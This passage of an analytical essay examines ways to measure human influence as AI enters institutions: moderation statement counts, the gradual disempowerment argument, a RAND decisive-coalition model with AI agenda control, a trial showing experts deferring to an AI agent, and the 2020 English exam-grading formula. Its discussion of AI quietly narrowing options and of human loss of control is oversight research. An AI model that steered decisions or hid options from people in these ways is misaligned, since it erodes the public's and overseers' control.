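Some people would object that high-volume decisions deserve the weight a count gives them. Papaevangelou and Votta describe content moderation as a form of political power, because platforms use it to set the conditions under which information circulates and so affect people's ability to form political opinions. A rule that removes a million posts can keep a subject out of public discussion, even if removing any one of them would rarely change anything. Likewise, a shopping service that delists millions of products can influence which shops survive and what people buy. On this view, a threshold would exclude the decisions through which platforms have most of their influence.

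The law leaves some room for this view. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, discussed recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The guidelines say it "cannot be excluded" that showing someone particular content is a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, notably when it can have serious consequences for them. The wording is cautious, and the condition about consequences is itself a threshold, but a count of serious decisions can't automatically leave out recommendations.

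Small decisions can matter in bulk, as the objection says, but that doesn't justify using the number of statements to measure how much they matter. Delisting a product that nobody had looked at for a year counts the same as delisting one that a million people were about to see. In the second half of 2025, Pinterest's median decision came 372 days after users posted the content, when many of the pins had probably already had most of their viewers. A platform that removed harmful posts within an hour could affect what people see far more while issuing far fewer statements.

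The database also omits most of the decisions that this argument is about. Platforms must file a statement when they demote a post for breaking the rules, but not every time their software ranks one acceptable post above another. YouTube reported 479 million monthly users in the EU. That figure may be too high, but showing each of them a single screen of ten recommendations would involve about 4.8 billion choices, more than all the statements that 367 platforms filed in six months. A count that includes delistings because they influence what people see should also include these choices, and Google Shopping's share of the total would then be tiny.

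Measuring the effect on what people see and buy would be more informative. A shopping service could report the share of product searches in which its filter removed at least one item that would otherwise have appeared on the first page. A social network could report how many daily views posts were getting before it removed them. If a filter deletes a million listings that no one opens, the counts of statements and decisions both rise by a million, but the share of affected searches stays at zero.

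## Which unit tracks human influence

Many people who measure algorithmic involvement care less about the software than about human influence, which is how much people's wishes and judgments determine institutions' outcomes. They fear that this influence could shrink over many years through changes that each look sensible, and they want an indicator that would show the decline while there is still time to respond.

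### Why institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people control institutions partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without them. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. If it treats them badly enough, they can work slowly, leave or refuse orders. As AI takes over more human labour and thinking, institutions will need people less and may have less reason to serve them, even if nobody intends this and elections continue as before.

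The Finnish Tax Administration estimates that it would need about 2,000 more staff without its automation. That is a saving, but on this argument it also slightly reduces people's leverage, because tax collection no longer depends on those 2,000 people coming to work. This is probably harmless in a country where voters choose the parliament that writes the tax rules. It would matter more if the same thing happened in the army, the courts and most private companies at once.

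Nobody can test the argument directly yet, but oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison because their governments depend less on taxing people's work. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, discusses Norway, which pays for about a quarter of its government spending with oil money and is still a democracy. This is only mildly reassuring, because the other three-quarters comes from other sources and oil does not replace clerks or soldiers.

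In *AI as Social Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the idea that even human-level AI could lead to a truly "post-human" bureaucracy. They may be right, but a bureaucracy that still needed some people could need far fewer than today's, and those who remained might have little in common with the public.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the best measure is how much institutions still depend on human work and judgement. One indicator they propose is the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes. This indicator counts decisions, but only major ones, so a shopping service's delistings don't swamp everything else. The word "mainly" brings back the signature problem, because someone has to find out whether the executives who approved a merger had really considered it or had just accepted a recommendation.

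The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of gradual disempowerment and recent news about it. It covers AI's growing role in labour, creativity, governance, companionship and decision-making. No single unit suits all of these. The obvious units are hours or jobs for labour, people for companionship and decisions for governance. A dashboard can therefore show the trends side by side but can't sensibly add them up.

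News items can also reveal changes that a count would miss. In 2025 Albania appointed an AI called Diella as a government minister. According to the *Roundup*, Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped people use online government services, and the apparent hope was that it would slowly take on more responsibility for public procurement. A register could correctly list Diella as one system throughout, whether it was answering questions about forms or choosing who gets a government contract.

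### Coalitions on a five-member panel

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, try to measure the distribution of decision-making power itself. Their report for RAND, a US research organisation, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its central concept is the decisive coalition, which *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* (2020) traces to the economist Kenneth Arrow. In a simple vote, a coalition is decisive if its members can determine the outcome by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive.

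Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many members are human and how many are AI systems. For example, on a hypothetical panel of five people that awards housing grants by majority vote, any three can approve or refuse a grant, so there are ten minimal coalitions of three. The table shows what happens when the membership changes.

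| Panel | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Places held by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 10 | 3 | 100% |
| Three humans, after the loss of two seats | 3 | 2 | 100% |
| Three humans and two separate AI models | 10 | 3 | 60% |
| Two humans and three separate AI models | 10 | 3 | 40% |
| Two humans, and one AI model with three seats | 1 | 1 | 0% |

In the third row, one of the ten minimal coalitions is all human, six contain two humans, and three contain one, so humans hold 18 of the 30 places. The coalitions have the same number and size as those for the all-human panel and differ only in composition.

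The last two panels both give three seats to AI, but the humans are much weaker on the final one. When three separate models hold those seats, they might disagree, and then the humans' votes would matter. On the final panel, one model holds all three seats and always has a majority. This matches what Moon and Boudreaux identify as the formal end state of this process, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Counting only AI seats would miss the difference between the two panels, which is a good reason to count models as well.

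The end state can arise without AI, because a human chair who could settle every application alone would also be the panel's only minimal coalition. Someone using the metrics therefore needs to check both how many groups hold power and whether those groups contain people.

The panel can lose power without any change in its membership. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI reduces human agency: humans lose seats, AI systems gain them, or AI controls the agenda by shaping which options reach the humans. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle because people never learn about the options AI excluded.

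Suppose the panel again has five human members, but software now chooses which applications they see. The panel's votes alone still give ten all-human minimal coalitions. In the whole process, however, approving a grant takes the software and three panel members, while the software can refuse one by itself. The metrics can therefore detect agenda control, but only if the analysis starts with all the applications submitted rather than those that reach the panel.

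A more basic limitation is that rules about who can decide don't show how people use that power. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, warned that analysing the power rules give people helps to predict their behaviour but isn't enough on its own. Five humans who always vote as a chatbot advises have the same decisive coalitions as five who have never used one. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum level of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as military applications, but a panel that always followed a chatbot's advice could meet that requirement without any member exercising judgement.

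Boudreaux also recommends tracking trends in behaviour, including how often humans override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI handles one task or many. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making. The override rate seems the most promising of these behavioural measures, but it is easy to misread.

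### Experts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial of how much experts defer to AI. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The experts had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Without their knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

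The experts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. A log of these decisions would record the experts going against the agent 14% of the time, but that figure understates their influence, because they would sometimes have agreed with the agent anyway. If they followed the agent on some decisions and made up their own minds on the rest, they would have agreed with it by chance on half of the rest. The 14% of decisions where they disagreed would then be matched by another 14% where they agreed independently. The experts would therefore have settled 28% of the decisions and the agent 72%, which matches the 72-point effect that Herdagdelen and colleagues estimated.

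The agent apparently influenced the final recommendation mostly through the earlier steps. A further coin flip determined which recommendation the agent favoured, but its estimated effect of 17 percentage points could have been due to chance. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's positions on the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An auditor who checked only whether the expert had overruled the agent's final advice would have missed most of this influence.

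The trial had only 50 experts, and they weren't deciding cases about individuals. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. Benefit officers who know that a claimant is entitled to the money may well defer less. The trial is still strong evidence that even a specialist's signature can conceal a great deal of AI influence.

### Adoption and disempowerment

Even an accurate measure of how much people use AI would not show whether AI had made them less powerful. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, makes this objection to many proposed indicators. If every programmer used AI to write all their code, adoption would be 100%, but the programmers might be building things they could never have built before. Boudreaux says AI has increased his agency in many ways, because he can now write apps and simulations. He also tries to set out his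 own ideas before asking a model, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

The same difficulty arises with decisions about people. One caseworker might use software to find a missing payslip in a 300-page file and then grant a claim that would otherwise have failed. Another might see only a red or green light and act on that. If each handled a thousand claims, the counts of models, deployments, decisions and affected people would be the same for both.

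The post suggests pairing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. An interviewer could ask the second caseworker what they would do if they disagreed with a red light, and whether anyone had ever done it. The post also suggests finding out whether people can predict what a system will do. In its example, an artist with a particular picture in mind has more control than someone who types prompts and picks the best result.

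Interviews can reveal how a job has changed, but they measure deference poorly. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, more than half of the experts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A survey that asked them who had decided would have overstated how much they relied on their own judgement.

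Figures from AI companies about how people use their products also need careful interpretation because, as the *Roundup* points out, companies have an incentive to adjust the boundaries between categories. For example, a study of ChatGPT usage by OpenAI and others had a "self-expression" category that combined relationships and personal reflection with games and role-play. A researcher who wanted to know how many people confide in a chatbot would need the two groups separated.

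A more direct test is to plant errors. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending human overseers examples they should flag and checking whether they do. If an agency slipped 100 plainly wrong recommendations into its caseworkers' queue and the caseworkers stopped only 15, it would have good evidence that they were approving most recommendations without really checking them. The test needs safeguards so that no real claimant loses money, and it works only if caseworkers can't tell the planted cases from real ones.

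A commenter on the post notes that planted errors will mostly be the kinds of mistakes that someone expected. The test also doesn't measure what the institution does next. Caseworkers might flag 95 of the 100 errors, but if managers take two months to act, or refuse to reverse a decision because they fear liability, the flags will hardly help claimants.

### Five changes that test the units

A useful indicator of human influence should change when influence changes and stay still when it doesn't. The following table is original analysis, not a published result. It applies this test to the four units by working through five invented changes, with everything else held constant:

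- Two hundred employers that each had their own hiring tool switch to one vendor's model.
- A spam filter blocks twice as many messages, because the same senders have doubled their output.
- A benefits agency that already scores every claimant for fraud starts using a second tool to choose whom to call in for an interview, which caseworkers used to decide.
- The agency cuts the time for reviewing a fraud score from twenty minutes to one. Caseworkers used to change 10% of the outcomes and now change none, but they still sign every decision.
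- A register that listed a tool as one entry starts listing its five functions separately.

| Change | Models | Deployments | Decisions | People | Human influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers switch to one vendor | From 200 to 1 | Same | Same | Same | Probably falls, and partly moves to the vendor |
| Spam filtering doubles | Same | Same | Double | Same | Hardly changes |
| Second tool for the same claimants | One more | One more | Rise | Same | Falls |
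| Effective review ends | Same | Same | Same | Same | Falls |
| Register splits an entry | Same, though the register shows four more | Same | Same | Same | Same |

None of the four counts changes when effective review ends, although this may be the clearest loss of human influence in the table. If the agency handles 10,000 claims a year, about 1,000 claimants now get the outcome the software recommended instead of a different one. A count of solely automated decisions, like the Swedish auditors', would rise if the agency formally abolished the review, but it doesn't change here because the caseworkers still sign.

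The number of affected people stays the same in every row. It therefore never falsely indicates a change in influence, but it also doesn't reflect any of the three changes in which influence probably falls. This is partly due to the saturation problem, since the second tool applies only to people the first had already reached.

The number of models falls when the employers switch and rises when the agency adds a tool. Human influence probably falls both times, so neither a rise nor a fall in the number is a reliable warning. To interpret a fall, someone would have to know whether institutions had stopped using software or had all bought the same product.

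The count of decisions gives the most misleading result. It rises most when spam doubles, which hardly matters for human influence, and in a national total that increase could easily hide the new decisions at the benefits agency.

The employers may not have lost influence. If their old tools were so badly documented that nobody could adjust them, a vendor's model with clear settings might give hiring managers more control. Managers can also ignore the grades, as Workday says its customers are free to do. But the vendor's staff, whom no applicant or employer elected, now decide what makes a good applicant, replacing 200 independent sets of choices with one.

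A different choice of changes would also make some units look better. Suppose fifty agencies that used software on half their claimants extended it to the other half, whom staff had previously assessed alone. The numbers of decisions and affected people would both double and human influence would probably fall, but the numbers of models and deployments would stay at fifty. Counts of decisions and people therefore track the spread of software to new cases reasonably well, but are a poor measure of what happens to human judgement after the software arrives.

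### A formula for exam grades

All five changes concern people who handle individual cases, but human choices can also enter much earlier. In 2020 England cancelled its summer school exams because of the pandemic, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, designed a formula to produce grades. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, the formula did not use the teachers' grades. It predicted the spread of grades from the school's results in earlier years, adjusted for the current pupils' previous exam results, and then assigned grades by rank. Smaller classes relied partly or wholly on the teachers' grades.

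Suppose a class had 20 pupils and the formula predicted two As, eight Bs and ten Cs. The pupil ranked third would get a B, even if the teacher had judged that five pupils deserved an A. In England, about 39% of grades for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, were lower than the teachers' grades. Pupils received their results on 13 August, and four days later, after protests, the government let them have the teacher's grade if it was higher.

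A register could have listed this formula as one model, with one deployment at each exam board. The formula produced about 700,000 A-level grades, several for most pupils. If human influence means a person weighing up each case, there was very little, because nobody decided the final grades by looking at pupils' work. But officials had decided how much a school's past results should count and how to treat small classes, and ministers had told them to keep grades broadly in line with earlier years. Changing one of those choices could have changed thousands of grades.

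Human influence was large, but few people held it. A teacher could affect grades in larger classes only by changing the ranking, so moving one pupil up meant moving another down. By August a pupil could do nothing to affect the result except protest or appeal. The officials' power was less unusual than it may seem, since in an ordinary year a few people at the exam boards decide how many marks each grade requires. The main difference is that in an ordinary year a pupil can reach the required mark by writing better answers.

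In the RAND model's terms, a small, entirely human group of officials was close to being the only decisive coalition for these grades, but a larger coalition of pupils, parents and politicians was able to overrule it. Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of agency to AI might become permanent: the AIs would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to take it back, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly. None of these applied in England. The formula had no control over whether the government kept it, and teachers had already written down an alternative set of grades. Reversing the decision would have been much harder if the government had never asked for those grades. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and the teachers' unused grades show how much a ready alternative can help.

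The case also shows why a measure of human influence has to record how many people share it. People are in charge whether a few officials or thousands of examiners set exam grades, but the public has much less protection against a bad choice when only a few decide. The economist Myerson (2026) raises this concern on a global scale in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that AI's economic benefits may come with a threat of concentrated power that could undermine vital political institutions.

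Two systems that both decide cases without human review can leave people with very different amounts of influence. Ofqual's officials could read their formula and choose each part of it. The developers of a model that learns from past cases choose the data and the goal, but not the weight of each factor, which they may be unable to explain. Sweden's tax software applies rules that legislators and officials can read and rewrite. It may even give parliament more influence than before, since software applies a rule the same way every time, while clerks may interpret it differently.

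### A combined indicator

Because each count misses something, a better indicator would combine several measurements. A statistical office could start with a fixed list of types of consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and benefits. For each type, it would estimate the share of cases that involved an algorithm, the effective number of models, and how often humans changed the outcome. To count each person once, it could randomly select one decision of that type per person per year.

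If *a* is the share of people whose sampled decision involved an algorithm, and *c* is the share of those decisions in which humans changed the outcome, the share of people whose outcome followed the software is

*a* × (1 − *c*)

| Kind of decision | Algorithm involved | Outcomes humans changed | Outcome followed the software | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40% | 50% | 20% | 2.2 |
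| Loans | 95% | 20% | 76% | 5 |
| Benefits | 90% | 10% | 81% | 30 |
| Average | | | 59% | |

These invented figures show why the share of decisions involving an algorithm is not enough to measure human influence. Loans have the highest share, but benefit outcomes match the software's output more often because staff change fewer of them. Hiring looks best on both measures but depends on the fewest models.

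This indicator tracks the five changes better than any raw count. If benefit officers stop changing outcomes, the benefits figure rises from 81% to 90% and the average from 59% to 62%. If employers switch to one vendor, the effective number for jobs falls. Doubling the spam or splitting a register entry has no effect, because spam is not on the list and the indicator doesn't use register entries. The agency's second tool, which took the choice of whom to interview away from caseworkers, won't change the indicator unless the list includes that decision.

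A team of four could read 400 files for each of 20 kinds of decision in about a year. If staff change 10% of outcomes, the margin of error with samples of that size is about three percentage points. The office would easily notice if staff stopped changing outcomes altogether but could miss a decline from 10% to 8%.

Interpreting the change rate is a bigger problem. Suppose one agency's software is wrong in 20 of every 100 cases and staff correct 10 of them. Another agency's software is wrong in 2 of every 100 and staff correct both. The change rates are 10% and 2%, so human influence looks five times as strong at the first agency, even though its staff miss half the errors and the second agency's staff miss none. A falling change rate could mean that caseworkers have stopped trying to correct the software or that the software has improved. Planting the same errors at both agencies would help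 distinguish these explanations, and reports should give the results alongside the change rate.

Shortlists can make the change rate meaningless. If software picks five of 500 applicants and a manager interviews them and hires one, the manager makes a real choice among the five, but the software decides the other 495 outcomes without any human considering them. The office must therefore sample from everyone who applied, which is harder for jobs than for benefits because employers may keep no file.

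The indicator would also treat Swedish tax software and an unexplained score from a private company the same way if staff changed neither. That would be unfair to Sweden, where legislators can rewrite the tax rules. A further column could record whether people wrote the rule, whether they can read it, and who can change it. For the English exam grades, the entry would show a readable formula that a few officials controlled. The column would be hard to average because it would contain descriptions rather than numbers, but it would be no less useful.

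Reducing everything to one number would require many more judgements. *AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding* describes an index of 27 countries that combines 29 AI-specific indicators with 88 indicators of democratic health. Its designers chose to limit missing data to 30% and to put different measurements on one scale using min-max normalisation, which usually gives the lowest value in a group 0, the highest 1 and the rest a score in between. If an office rescaled human influence this way each year, and every country lost the same amount, the scores would not change. That would not affect a ranking, but it would defeat the purpose of an indicator meant to warn of a general decline.

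An office would do better to publish the columns separately and keep the same list of decisions for several years. Averaging the effective number into a single score could hide a country's growing dependence on one vendor if human review rose slightly at the same time. A fixed list will gradually go out of date as institutions invent new kinds of decision. When the office updates the list, it could publish both the old and new versions for a year, as it would when changing the basket of goods used to measure inflation.

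Even then, the indicator would cover only part of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. A country could keep effective human review for every loan, job and benefit claim while its government came to rely on taxing a few highly automated companies, and so had less need of the public's work and consent. A statistical office could look for this by tracking the share of state revenue from taxes on people's work, a figure many finance ministries already have.
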